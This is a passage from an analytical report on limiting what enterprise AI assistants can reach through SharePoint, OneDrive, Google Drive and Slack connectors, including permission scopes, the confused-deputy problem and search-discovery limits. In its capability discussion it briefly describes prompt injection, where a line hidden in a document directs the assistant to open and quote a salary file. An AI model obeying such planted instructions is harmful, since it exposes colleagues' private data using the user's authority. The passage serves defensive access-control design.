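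The finding applies to SharePoint and OneDrive, not to mailboxes. An Exchange Administrator manages the email system, but the role doesn't include reading other people's mail. That requires delegated access to the mailbox. The researcher thinks administrators' access probably extends to standard channels in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, but treats this as provisional. Administrators can't open private channels unless they are members.

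Anthropic's reply is public only in the researcher's paraphrase. The company said that the connector uses delegated permissions and that Microsoft's permission model already gives accounts with a privileged role access to other users' data. Because the connector reflects that access, Anthropic saw no gap. The researcher calls this position technically defensible but maintains that the documentation should have warned customers.

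Parts of the case are well documented. Microsoft counts administrative roles among a user's rights in its description of delegated access. Anthropic publishes the connector's scopes, and in October 2026 its guide still included the promise about private files, with no exception for administrators.

The claim that the role alone gives access to nearly every site is an inference, and Microsoft's description of the SharePoint Administrator role contradicts it. Administrators "don't have automatic access to all sites and each user's OneDrive", although they can give themselves access to any of them. The researcher attributes the wider access to "administrative override paths" and reports testing the connector, but publishes no query or result that demonstrates this access.

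If Microsoft's description is right, an administrator must take a deliberate step before Claude can search a colleague's files, so some of the friction remains. But the administrator may need to take that step only once per site. An administrator who joined fifty sites over the years to fix problems, and never left them, could search all fifty from a chat.

Anthropic is right about permissions, but its answer doesn't address the researcher's point about effort. A company can largely avoid the problem by restricting the connector to a group of standard accounts, as the researcher recommends and Microsoft's settings allow. Administrators would then use it only from an account without special rights. But Mara has no second account with fewer rights. For her and most of her colleagues, the assistant can still reach the 108 sites they can open but don't use.

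### Correcting permissions at source

The usual reply is that an organisation should change any permissions that don't match what it wants. This has a great advantage over any limit on the connector, because it protects the file from everyone who shouldn't have it. If Mara loses access to the redundancy plan, it can't be opened through her assistant, in her browser or by an intruder with her password, whereas limiting only the assistant would block just the first of these.

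Glean applies this reasoning to its own product. It lets customers exclude sites from its index and lists this among its recommended controls. But it warns that exclusions can make the product less useful, because staff can no longer search in Glean for files they can still open at the source. It adds that its built-in report can help a security team find and fix content that is too widely accessible, "negating the need to restrict content". Glean has an interest in discouraging exclusions, because a search product is worth more when it covers more. Its advice to fix access instead is still reasonable for any file whose permissions are plainly wrong.

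Tools for finding such files have improved. In November 2026, Microsoft announced that its SharePoint Admin Agent was generally available. Administrators can ask it for a prioritised list of overshared sites to review, or ask which sites are inactive or have no owner. Redmond says the technology is very different from what it was in March 2023, when Microsoft announced Copilot and customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle".

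Even so, many companies turn the assistant on before reviewing permissions. In the Syskit survey, 76% of organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions beforehand. Poireault reports that 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, yet only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. A well-run company could fail to produce the report within an hour, but the answers suggest that many respondents were confident without having checked recently.

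The work is slow mostly because it requires judgement. A program can find every site that is open to all staff, but it can't reliably tell which ones should be. Someone who knows the material has to decide, and often nobody is responsible for it. Syskit found that more than nine in ten organisations had workspaces without an owner, that only 16% had data ownership that worked in practice, and that half ran their governance with one or two people. Petri adds that the repair is expensive, that nobody scheduled it before the rollout, and that managers assumed the IT department was already doing it.

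Mara's company has 400 sites. If each review takes two hours, including the time to find someone who knows what the site is for, reviewing them all takes 800 hours. Two people who each spend one day a week on it would need 50 weeks. They can start with the riskiest sites, but staff will keep creating new sites and sharing old ones in the meantime. A correction can also mistakenly cut someone off from a file they need.

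NTNU, which has about 9,000 employees, ran a pilot and concluded that it was not ready to introduce Copilot across the university, partly because its own data was not in good enough order. Datatilsynet recommends starting in small steps, with selected roles and suitable tasks. A company that has already switched its assistant on for everyone needs some protection while it makes the corrections, and limits on what the connector can find can provide it.

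### What correct permissions leave open

Suppose the company finishes cutting Mara's access from 120 sites to the 40 she might properly need at some point in the year. The marketing summary still requires only 2, so the assistant can reach twenty times as many sites as the task requires. Permissions have to cover everything in a person's job, including the rare parts, so they are nearly always wider than the task at hand.

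European data protection law ties the limit more closely to the task, requiring personal data to be relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of its use. Datatilsynet distinguishes this requirement from access control, whose main aim as a security measure is to keep data confidential. In its example, an official uses Copilot to answer an applicant's email, and Copilot may draw on nearby emails, chats and calendar entries to make the reply more relevant, thereby using information about other people. Even if the official is allowed to open those messages, using them may not be necessary for the reply.

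*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on this difference in 125 workplace scenarios. In each one, an assistant searches a user's data and passes information to someone else, such as a superior or an outside partner. A scenario normally contains four items that the message needs and four sensitive ones that the recipient shouldn't get. A permission check would let all eight through, because the user has access to them. In a negotiation, for instance, the user may know the company's walk-away price, which the other side must not learn.

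The nine models tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16% to 51% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, partly because it shared less information overall, including only 53% of the items recipients needed. GPT-5 conveyed 93% of the needed items and disclosed something sensitive in 28% of cases. Models that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to leak more.

The rates may be out of date, since the models date from 2025 or earlier. The scenarios are also synthetic, and a language model did the scoring, although it agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The design of the test matters more here than the scores, because correcting the user's permissions would not have removed any of the sensitive items. To keep those items out of the model's context, a company would need to either set permissions for each task or narrow what the connector may reach.

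## Granting only chosen sites and files

A company can limit its connector to named sites, folders or files by giving it a selected-resource grant instead of a scope for all files. The grant shrinks *A*, the application's part in the formula for delegated reach, *A* ∩ *U*. Mara's own rights don't change, so she can still open all 120 of her sites in a browser.

Microsoft and Google both offer grants of this kind. In Microsoft 365, an administrator usually chooses the sites an application can access, while in Google Drive the user picks the files. Either arrangement works well if somebody already knows which items the assistant needs, but much less well if the assistant is supposed to find them.

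### Sites chosen by an administrator

Microsoft introduced its scope for this purpose, `Sites.Selected`, in 2021. At first it worked only for applications with their own standing access. Microsoft's *SharePoint now supports delegated Sites.Selected authentication* (2024) announced that it would also work for applications acting for a signed-in user, as Mara's assistant does.

With an ordinary scope such as `Files.Read.All`, an application gains access as soon as an administrator consents. Consent to `Sites.Selected` opens nothing by itself. Microsoft requires three steps:

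1. An administrator consents to the scope for the application in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system.
2. Someone with sufficient rights sends a request to the particular site's `/permissions` address, giving the application's identifier and a role such as "read" or "write".
3. The application obtains a token that contains the scope and sends it with its calls.

If any step is missing, the application has no access. An administrator can later delete the grant on one site, or withdraw consent to the scope, which cuts the application off from every site it reached through that scope.

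SharePoint stores each grant as a record of an application, a resource and a role. When a call arrives, SharePoint checks for a record on the requested item or on something that contains it, such as its site. A record with an adequate role is enough for application access, but for delegated access the user's own permissions must also allow the call.

If an administrator grants the assistant only Mara's 12 sites, its reach on her behalf falls from 120 sites to 12. But the record has no field for the user, so if colleagues use the same assistant, *A* has to include their sites too. If the whole company needs 380 of its 400 sites, the grant excludes only 20, and the assistant can still reach at least 100 of Mara's 120. A selected grant therefore reduces access far more for a small pilot group than for a whole company. A company that builds its own connector could register a separate application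 for each department, each with its own grants. This is harder with a vendor's ready-made connector, which may be a single application for everybody.

Microsoft has added similar scopes for lists, folders and single files. These allow tighter grants, but a SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from the folder and site above it, and a grant on anything smaller than a site breaks that inheritance. Microsoft limits how many items can have their own permissions, so an administrator can't rely on granting access to thousands of files individually.

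If Mara needs a site that hasn't been granted, she has to ask an administrator because she can't grant it herself. The API request that grants access requires the scope `Sites.FullControl.All`, since whoever makes it could give an application full control of the site.

### Files picked by the user

Google's `drive.file` scope lets an application access the files it created and the files a user has chosen to open with it. The user normally chooses files through the Google Picker, a window that looks much like Drive.

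In the version Google documents for desktop and mobile apps, the app opens a browser tab and requests only the `drive.file` scope. Mara signs in, browses her Drive in the picker, selects the marketing plan and confirms. Google then sends the browser back to the app with the plan's identifier and a code. The app exchanges the code for a token, which it uses with the identifier to open the plan.

The picker shows Mara far more than the app receives. In *drive.file scope*, a developer discussion started by Wells (2019), Eric Koleda of Google explained that the picker relies on the user's own sign-in to Google as well as the app's token. If the token alone were enough, a developer could imitate the picker's requests and read details of files that nobody had picked. Google still requires users to be signed in when they use the picker with `drive.file`.

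A picker that the vendor runs gives much weaker protection. Merge's *What scopes are required for file storage integrations?* explains that Merge, which connects other companies' software to file stores, uses `drive.readonly` to show people the files they can choose from. That scope covers everything in the user's Drive. Merge promises to process only the chosen files, but Google would not stop it from reading the others.

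Koleda confirmed in 2019 that picking a folder did not give an app access to the files in it. Google's current instructions still let an app offer folders in the picker but don't guarantee access to their contents, so a developer should test this before relying on it. If the limit still holds, Mara has to select the 40 files in a campaign folder rather than the folder itself, though she can select several at once. She also has to pick any file that a colleague adds later. Microsoft's inherited grants cover new files automatically, which is convenient for a new draft of the plan but also gives the app access to a salary review saved there by mistake.

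Access to picked files also accumulates. Steven Bazyl, another participant in the 2019 discussion, explained that Google ties the permission to the app rather than to a particular token. Each new token therefore works for every file the user has granted so far. If Mara picks three different files on each of 230 working days, the assistant can reach 690 files by the end of the year, although each task needed only three.

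Microsoft's *Files.ReadWrite.Selected* permission gives an app access for several hours after the user selects a file, according to its entry in an independent guide to Graph permissions. But it exists only for Office file handlers, which are add-ons that open particular kinds of file, and apps should not use it to call Graph directly, so a connector built on Graph can't depend on it.

### The confused deputy

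The file picker applies an old idea in computer security, that pointing to an object should also grant the right to use it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) makes the classic argument for this idea, beginning with an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The company let the compiler write files in its own home directory so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

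Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and had no way to specify which one to use. Checking the file name would not have solved the problem, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to another directory, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. The engineers added a command that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

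Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it. Hardy's employer made an operating system built on capabilities, so he had a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument doesn't depend on that product.

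Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority". Common file systems lack it. A program can name any file, and the system then checks whether any of the program's authority covers that file. The paper calls authority ambient when a program doesn't have to select which authority it is using.

An assistant with a scope for all files has ambient authority over everything Mara may read. If a line hidden in the marketing plan tells it to quote the salary file, the assistant can use Mara's authority to open a file that a stranger named, much as happened at Tymshare. If Mara has picked only the marketing plan, the assistant may still obey the line and request the salary file, but Google will refuse. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post by the security company Semgrep about applying capabilities to AI agents, states the principle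 as "You can't name something you can't touch."

Google's version is looser. The identifier it returns only names a file, and Google checks a separate record of which files the app may use. If Mara picked the salary file in March, and in October the assistant follows an instruction hidden in another document to open it, Google will allow the request. A stricter design would give the assistant references only to the files she supplied for the current task. Hardy noted that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

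How far the theory can protect an assistant also depends on how the assistant designates objects. In *Confused deputy* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Miller describes the argument of the 2003 paper as precise but not formal. Loosely stated, it holds that a deputy is safe from this attack if it designates objects only by capabilities. A language model mostly designates things in words, so the software around it would have to translate "the salary file" into a reference. A hidden instruction could influence that translation unless the software accepted only references that came from the user.

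### When the assistant has to find the file

Users can grant access to a file without extra work. Yee (2004) observes in *Aligning Security and Usability* that people already choose files in dialog boxes, so the system can give a program access to a file when the user chooses it. Yee calls this security by designation and prefers it to security by admonition, in which the system warns the user or asks for confirmation, because a person who has just chosen a file knows why the program needs it.

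Yee made an exception for search tools, which need access to the entire disk. Users could not practically designate every file, so he proposed that they grant this access by installing the tools in a special folder. An AI assistant falls under this exception whenever it has to search, but unlike an ordinary search tool, it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

The Google Picker avoids part of the problem by leaving the search to the user. This works well for the marketing plan, where she has one or two files to choose. It works poorly for her question about expiring supplier contracts, because she would have to find and pick all 44 before the assistant could read them, and the assistant could not find any she missed.

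An assistant using `drive.file` can search Google Drive, but only among files it already has access to. In the forum thread *Visibility of files and folder using the Google Drive API*, a developer was puzzled that their app could see files it had created but none that the same user had created in a browser. A reply named `drive.file` as the likely cause. Mara's assistant would therefore find the marketing plan only if she had already picked it.

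Arcade has a tool for the second case. When the assistant can't read a file the user expects to exist, it can use the tool to produce a link to Google's picker, then try again once the user has chosen the file. If Mara refers to several files, another tool checks them all first and can return one link for those she hasn't granted access to.

In the setup instructions for its own Drive MCP server, Google tells companies to add both `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`. An app may use any scope it holds, so `drive.readonly` lets the assistant read every eligible file that Mara can, and adding `drive.file` doesn't narrow this access. Google probably includes `drive.file` for the server's tools that create and change files. With `drive.file` alone, Google's test prompt about the marketing plan would fail on a new connection, because the assistant would have nothing to search.

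Google holds other developers to a stricter standard. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* classes `drive.readonly` as restricted and `drive.file` as non-sensitive, so developers who use `drive.file` avoid an additional security assessment. A developer may use the broader scope if picking individual files "justifiably does not fit your use case". An assistant that searches a whole Drive could reasonably claim this exception. But in *Google Drive builtin app verification*, the developer of a command-line program reported that Google's reviewers did not consider the need to access existing files a sufficient reason for the full `drive` scope, even though the program had no graphical interface in which to show a picker.

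The two scopes also differ in whether an app can edit files. `drive.readonly` lets it read every file but change none, while `drive.file` covers only a few files but lets the app edit those the user can edit. Mara needs an assistant that can read only two documents and can't edit them, and neither scope provides that.

Some customers will go without a product if it doesn't offer the narrower scope. In *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer of Asana, which makes project-management software, reports that their organisation blocks any application that requests full access to Drive. Several teams there want Asana's Drive integration but can't use it because it requests that access. People attaching a file to a task usually know which file they want, so choosing it from a picker would be little extra work. This is one post about a project-management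 tool, so it doesn't show that customers would accept the same limit on an assistant they bought to find things.

### Why Microsoft's search ignores selected grants

Google's `drive.file` permission limits an app's search to the files that app may use. Microsoft Graph has no equivalent for selected sites. Its keyword search of sites requires `Sites.Read.All` and, according to Microsoft's reference page, does not support the `Sites.Selected` application permission. Anthropic says its connector cannot use selected permissions "because the underlying search is tenant-wide", meaning that it covers an organisation's whole Microsoft 365 environment. An administrator can revoke `Sites.Read.All`, but this blocks SharePoint altogether, so a company must give the connector access to either every site the user may read or none.

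The mismatch may also reveal information about sites the application was not granted. Jone (2026), in *Graph Search API returns all sites despite "Sites.Selected" App-Only permission*, tested an application with standing access whose token contained only `Sites.Selected`. A request to list sites returned nothing, but a search returned 1,349 sites, including some that Jone had never granted. The results contained names and web addresses, but Jone did not report opening any documents in those sites.

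A moderator on Microsoft's forum said this behaviour was expected. The moderator wrote that search uses an index of the whole tenant and does not evaluate `Sites.Selected` when it answers a query, and that there was no supported way to make it do so.

Another developer, Michal Kubis, reported a different result in a comment on Microsoft's 2024 announcement. He wrote that the same search did not work with `Sites.Selected` alone, and that adding a broader scope such as `Sites.Read.All` made it search everywhere. His account fits Microsoft's documentation better, since Microsoft would normally refuse a request that lacks a required scope. Microsoft may have changed something between the two reports, or Jone may have encountered a fault. An administrator who relies on `Sites.Selected` to hide the names of sites should test it with Jone's query. By either account, an application can't limit Microsoft's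 search to the sites it has been granted.

Anthropic's explanation is accurate, but a tenant-wide search can still apply narrow grants. A search service can't read every document for each query, so it reads them beforehand and builds an index of which words occur where. Because any employee may search for any word, the index has to cover the whole organisation, and the program that builds it needs equally broad access.

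The search service needs a broad index, but it could still limit each application's results to the sites that application has been granted, since SharePoint already records each grant. Microsoft built the service to leave out matches the user may not open, but not matches from sites the application may not reach. An application therefore needs a scope for all sites even when it only has to search two.

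The moderator suggested listing the files in each permitted site, or filtering a list's entries, because these calls return only what the grant covers. Neither offers full-text search, but for a small grant they may be enough. If Mara's 5,000 files are spread evenly over her 120 sites, her 12 regular sites hold about 500. At ten words each, their titles come to 5,000 words, and the model could read the whole list. To search the text of those files, at 2,000 words each, the connector would have to fetch a million words or keep its own index.

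### Finding out what the application may reach

The connector needs a list of the permitted sites before it can list their files, but developers found that Graph did not provide one. In *Retrieve all granted sharepoint sites with sites.selected permission (Graph API)*, lukas1275 (2023) asked Microsoft for a function that returns this list. In July 2024 another customer wrote that there still seemed to be no easy way to get it.

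This gap makes it hard to build a usable application. In *Graph API* (2024), a thread on Microsoft's forum, a developer described an application that could open files in a site if the user typed in the site's identifier, but could not show the user which sites were available. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, answered that an application with `Sites.Selected` could not get this information. In November 2025 someone else suggested searching for all sites with `Sites.Read.All`. That would give the application the scope the developer was trying to avoid, and the results would not be limited to the sites it had been granted.

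The limitation appears to have persisted into 2026. In January, Jone requested a list of sites and got an empty result, even though the application had grants. Jone also mentioned that the call might return "only the specific site", so the behaviour may vary and a connector can't depend on it.

The way SharePoint stores grants probably contributes to the difficulty. Miller and colleagues describe permissions as a table with a row for each program or user and a column for each resource. An access list stores the column for one resource, showing who may use it, while a capability system stores rows, showing what each program or user may use. SharePoint works like an access list because it looks for a grant on the site or file itself. To find everything one application may reach, somebody has to check every site or keep a separate list and update it with each change.

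### Whether filtering the results is equivalent

A connector could hold `Sites.Read.All`, search as Mara, and discard results from outside her 12 sites before they reach the model. It would also have to refuse to open files outside those sites, because filtering only the search results would still let the assistant open any file it has a link to.

Such a filter can leave a search with few or no results even when permitted files match. Suppose each query returns the 25 best matches, and each match is equally likely to come from any of Mara's 120 sites. If the filter allows 12 of those sites, an average of 25 × 12/120 = 2.5 matches get through, and the chance that none does is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If it allows only the 2 sites that today's task needs, the average falls to 0.4 and the chance of an empty result rises to about 66%. The marketing plan might be the 26th match, which the connector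 can reach by fetching more pages until it has enough results. If the search language allows it, it is better to name the permitted sites in the query, so that the service ranks only files from those sites.

The filter has to cover more than the list of files, because the response in Jone's test also included the total number of matches and whether more were available. Passing on the original total would reveal that hidden files exist, as would a warning about missing results.

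With these precautions, Mara could get the same answer through a filter as through a true grant. But with a filter, the connector's token can open all 120 sites, so a programming mistake or a stolen token exposes them all, whereas under a true grant Microsoft never sends the connector data from the other 108. The filter still protects against prompt injection, as does any rule enforced outside the model.

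### Glean's comparison of full and selected access

Glean, which copies SharePoint content into its own search index, has compared the two arrangements for its customers. Glean supports both but lists `Sites.Selected` as "not recommended". Its main findings are these:

| | Full control of all sites | `Sites.Selected` |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection of sites and sub-sites | Yes | No |
| Management overhead | Low | Very High |
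| Microsoft's user-activity data for ranking results | Supported | Unavailable |
| Permission scope | Wide | Narrow |

Under `Sites.Selected`, an administrator must manually authorise Glean to read every site and sub-site. Someone must also add each one to a list in Glean, because Glean can't otherwise identify which sites to read. A new site stays out of Glean's results until both steps are done.

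Glean does not say how many hours "Very High" means. If the two steps together take five minutes per site, Mara's company needs about 33 hours for its 400 sites, plus time for new ones. That is a tedious week, but far less than the 800 hours it would take to review permissions on the same sites. A pilot with 12 sites would take one hour. The need to authorise sub-sites separately may also come partly from Glean's own setup, since Microsoft says that lower levels inherit a grant made on a site collection (a top-level site and the sites beneath it).

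The effect of losing ranking data is harder to estimate. Microsoft's data on user activity can help a search engine rank matching files, and Glean warns that results may be worse without it but doesn't say by how much. Glean can still rank files by their content and by what people do in Glean itself.

Selected access limits which sites Glean can reach, but Glean still needs full control of each one. It relies on a SharePoint interface for permissions, and that interface returns an error if the application has only read access. Someone who stole Glean's credentials could therefore change or delete files in every selected site, although Glean uses its access mainly to read.

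Glean sells search, so it also has a reason to describe the alternative as laborious. It prefers to exclude content with an allowlist in its crawler, the program that fetches files for the index. This is safer than filtering search results, because content from unlisted sites never enters the index, but the crawler's credentials still give access to every site. Glean therefore also recommends monitoring for attempts to write data and adding a rule in Entra ID that accepts the credentials only from Glean's network address. The rule would stop a thief from using stolen credentials on their own computer, but an intruder who had broken into Glean's servers could still read the excluded sites.

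## Keeping items out of search results without revoking access

Anthropic's connector needs a scope that covers every SharePoint site because Microsoft's search covers them all. A company that can't narrow the scope may still be able to narrow what the search returns by using a discovery limit, a rule that keeps items out of lists and search results without changing the user's right to open them.

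Suppose the company applies such a limit to the personnel department's site. Mara's search for "Leeds" no longer returns the redundancy draft, but she can still open it if a colleague sends her the link, because she has permission to read it. The limit changes neither *A* nor *U* in the formula for delegated reach, *A* ∩ *U*.

Hiding a site from search by mistake does less harm than revoking an employee's access by mistake, because the employee can still open the site's files and keep working, even if the files are harder to find. An administrator who is unsure about a site's permissions can therefore hide it right away and check the permissions with its owner later.

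Microsoft has built two discovery limits for SharePoint. Both let a company introduce Copilot before it has finished correcting overshared sites.

### Restricted SharePoint Search

The older limit, Restricted SharePoint Search, is an allowlist. Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search* scheduled the feature's release for April to June 2024. An administrator lists up to 100 sites whose permissions someone has checked, and organisation-wide search and Copilot then leave out most of the rest. The limit applies to every employee, including those who don't use Copilot, and takes effect within an hour.

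Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* illustrates the purpose of this limit with the example of Alex, a marketing specialist. His company has a budgeting site that few people know about, and its owner never set the permissions properly. When Alex asks Copilot about budgets, it answers from that site. Once an administrator turns on the limit and leaves the site off the list of allowed sites, Copilot no longer uses it to answer him.

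Alex can still find a good deal that isn't on the list:

- OneDrive files, chats, emails and calendars he has access to
- files from sites he visits frequently
- files that people have shared with him directly
- files he has viewed, edited or created

The last three groups together cover only the most recent 2,000 items. The same page lists "sites that users already have permissions to" among the content that stays searchable. Taken literally, this would remove the limit, and it contradicts the example of Alex, so it is probably a drafting error.

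In Mara's company, an allowlist of 100 sites chosen without regard to her work would include about 30 of the 120 sites she can read (120 × 100/400). About 3 of her 12 regular sites would be among them, and the exception for frequently visited sites would restore files from the other 9. Her assistant could then search about 39 sites instead of 120. Microsoft suggests listing the most widely used sites, which would probably raise this number because Mara is more likely to have access to them.

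The exceptions bring what Mara can search closer to what her job covers, since she needs most of the sites she visits often. But they also keep an overshared file searchable for anyone who opened it recently, and they let a file from an unlisted site appear in her results once someone shares it with her. CIAOPS's *Restricted SharePoint Search Is Not the Fix You Think It Is* (2026), a consultant's criticism, compares the feature to "a curtain" for this reason.

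The list is capped at 100 entries but can cover more than 100 sites. SharePoint lets a company group related sites under a hub site, and a hub counts as one entry however many sites belong to it. In Microsoft's example, a personnel hub and its eight associated sites count as one. An administrator who lists a hub should therefore check the permissions on every site in it.

Microsoft calls the allowlist a short-term solution that is "not intended or scalable for long-term use". Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) gives 31 July 2026 as the last day a new organisation could turn it on and 31 January 2027 as the last day it works. Microsoft will not transfer existing settings to the replacement, so content on sites left off the allowlist may become searchable again.

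In mid-January, the search box in SharePoint and OneDrive on the web will move to Copilot Search, which can put a summary with sources above the results, according to Mats Warnolf AB's *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive* (2026). About two weeks later, if a company does nothing, that search box will start to cover sites the company has hidden since it introduced Copilot.

### Restricted Content Discovery

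The replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, reverses the default by leaving every site searchable until someone turns the setting on for that site. The setting keeps the site's files out of organisation-wide search and Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* recommends it for selected high-risk sites while their owners check permissions.

Suppose Mara's administrator finds 20 sites that are open to all staff and probably shouldn't be, and turns the setting on for each. Her assistant can now search 100 sites instead of 120. This is a smaller reduction than the allowlist gave, but it hides the sites most likely to cause harm. The administrator would have to turn the setting on for 300 sites, and for every new site staff create, to hide everything the allowlist hid.

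A script could do this quickly, but Microsoft warns that overusing the setting leaves search and Copilot with less to work from, which makes their answers incomplete or inaccurate. Berry (2026) notes in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* that the change may also require extra licences, which could be expensive. The allowlist comes with ordinary SharePoint plans, while Restricted Content Discovery belongs to a separate product, SharePoint Advanced Management.

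The setting has several gaps:

- It cannot cover OneDrive, where people keep their personal work files.
- It does not affect a search that starts from within the site, or Microsoft's feed of recommended content.
- On a site with more than 500,000 items, it can take more than a week to reach search and Copilot, because Microsoft has to update the index entry by entry.

The files stay in the index throughout, so formal legal searches still find them.

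At first, the setting still let users find files on a hidden site if they owned them or had recently interacted with them. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot and Microsoft 365 search would stop showing users files they had recently viewed, edited or shared if those files were on a hidden site. It first expected to finish the change that month but later moved the date to late September. The announcement doesn't mention files that a user owns but hasn't used recently.

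Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) welcomes the end of the exception for recently used files as the removal of a corner case and expects no dramatic effect. That is probably right for Mara, who doesn't need the personnel site for her work. It is less convincing for personnel staff, because the setting applies to everyone and can't exempt the people who work on that site. The exception partly made up for this, and without it a personnel officer's assistant can't find a draft the officer edited an hour ago.

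Microsoft is also removing Copilot buttons and menus from hidden sites. The officer can still open the draft directly. According to Microsoft's earlier documentation, Copilot could still summarise a document already open in Word, and Microsoft didn't mention Word in the July announcement.

### Whether Microsoft treats them as security boundaries

A security boundary is a limit that a system is meant to enforce even against someone trying to get past it. judeper's *Restricted SharePoint Search and Restricted Content Discovery*, an independent guide for administrators, states that the allowlist "is not a security boundary". Microsoft's main pages on the two features don't use the term for either, but they describe both in much the same way. Neither feature changes permissions, and Microsoft presents both as a way to gain time to correct those permissions.

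In the SharePoint admin center, the switch for Restricted Content Discovery appears under the heading "Restrict content from Microsoft 365 Copilot". An administrator who reads only the heading could reasonably assume that Copilot cannot use the content at all, and might postpone the permission review that the switch was meant to allow time for.

The heading also names only Copilot. *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, which reported the problem with administrators' accounts, advises companies to check that both features work with Claude before relying on them, because Microsoft designed them for Copilot.

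### Microsoft's test of four assistants

On 18 May 2026 Microsoft tested how Restricted Content Discovery affects Copilot and three rival assistants. Its testers gave each assistant the name of a file and a link to it, and asked for a summary. They repeated the request under different settings, including Restricted Access Control, which lets only members of chosen groups open a site, even if other people have permission to open its files.

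| Setting on the site | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Content Discovery, file recently used | Found | Found after several prompts that named the file and site | Found | Found |
| Restricted Content Discovery, file not recently used | Not found, but usable when open in an Office app | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Restricted Access Control, user outside the allowed groups | Reported that it couldn't access the file | No access | No access | Reported that it had found the file and summarised it from search metadata |

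In the first two rows, the setting appears to affect other companies' assistants about as much as it affects Copilot. Microsoft sells Copilot and wrote the paper to argue for it, so results that give Copilot little advantage are somewhat easier to believe.

These results are still thin evidence. Microsoft doesn't say how many times the tests were repeated, and a language model can respond differently to the same request. ChatGPT found the recently used file only after several prompts. The paper doesn't say whether the testers tried as many prompts for the file that nobody had used recently, so "not found" may partly reflect how soon they stopped.

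The second row is surprising because the prompt included a link to the file, the user had the right to open it, and a discovery limit shouldn't interfere with opening an item by its link. The assistants may have ignored the link and searched for the file's name, or their connectors may have had no tool for opening a web address. In either case, part of the protection depended on how the connectors worked at the time, and a vendor could remove that part by adding a tool that opens links.

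It is also unclear whether Restricted Content Discovery hides files from a connector that copies them into its own index. The setting changes entries in Microsoft's index, and a vendor's separate index would reflect the change only if the vendor had designed it to. Microsoft tested ChatGPT and Gemini, which both offer synced connectors, but its results for this setting don't distinguish synced from live access.

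Since the test, Microsoft has withdrawn the exception for recent use, so the first row no longer describes how Copilot should behave. Microsoft announced the change for Copilot and Microsoft's own search, and it probably also applies to other assistants that rely on that search, but a company should test this with a file one of its users has just edited.

The case in which Claude summarised a barred file is the reverse of a discovery limit, because the user had lost permission to open the file but search results still included a description of it. Microsoft doesn't specify which metadata Claude used, but a title and a few lines of preview would be enough for a high-level summary.

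Microsoft's search is probably partly responsible, because an assistant can't summarise metadata it never receives. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would start enforcing Restricted Access Control in search results, which implies that it hadn't fully done so before. The announcement covers SharePoint search, organisation-wide search and pages such as Office.com, but doesn't mention other companies' connectors. The leak that Microsoft found in May may therefore have disappeared, but the May results can't show whether it has.

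### Slack's limits on search

Slack users post messages in channels, which may be public within a company's workspace or private to their members, and send direct messages to individuals or small groups. Slack's Real-time Search API lets AI applications search Slack, but limits their access by type of conversation.

The application searches on behalf of a user and receives only messages and files that the user may see. In February 2026, Slack replaced the single scope for all such searches with separate scopes for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group direct messages. Only the scope for public channels is required. An administrator decides which of the others the application may request, and users then decide whether to grant them. According to Slack's *search:read.private scope*, users can later revoke their consent to searches of private channels.

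Mara could therefore use an assistant that searches public channels but can't read her conversation with her manager. She can't make that choice with Microsoft's two limits, because only administrators can set them.

The compulsory scope still covers every public channel in the workspace, including those the user hasn't joined. If Mara's company has 900 public channels and she belongs to 40, her assistant can search all 900. Colleagues who treat a quiet public channel as private face the same problem as owners of overshared files.

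Searching files requires a separate scope, which works only in combination with the scopes for channels. For example, an application with the scopes for searching files and public channels can find files in public channels. It needs another scope to download their contents.

Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* also describes a limit that depends on who will see the answer. If someone asks an application a question in a public channel, the search returns results only from public channels, even if that person has granted access to private ones. If the question comes from a private channel, the search covers that channel and the public ones in the same workspace. In a channel shared with another company, it covers only that channel. This limit protects against the kind of leak that can occur when Mara shares a chat that summarizes a file her colleagues can't open. It depends on Slack having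 information about where the answer will appear, so it can't help when she uses an assistant outside Slack.

Another safeguard has the same restriction. An application inside Slack may use a bot token, which represents the application rather than a person. Every search with a bot token also needs an action token, which the application receives when someone messages or mentions it, so it can't search until then. An assistant outside Slack has to use the person's own token, which needs no action token, so it could search at any time without Slack requiring any sign that Mara had asked it to.

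Slack allows only two kinds of apps to use the interface: those a company builds for itself and those listed in Slack's public directory. It bans unlisted distributed apps, which developers offer to other companies without a directory listing. An unknown vendor therefore can't use the interface to collect messages from hundreds of customers by persuading companies like Mara's to install an unlisted search tool.

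Slack's contract terms also forbid applications from storing or copying the data they retrieve, training models on it, or scraping a workspace for purposes unrelated to users' queries. Slack can see the searches an application makes, but it can't directly see what happens to the results on the vendor's computers. It can remove an application that breaks the terms, but by then the vendor already has the data.

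### Reading a channel's full history

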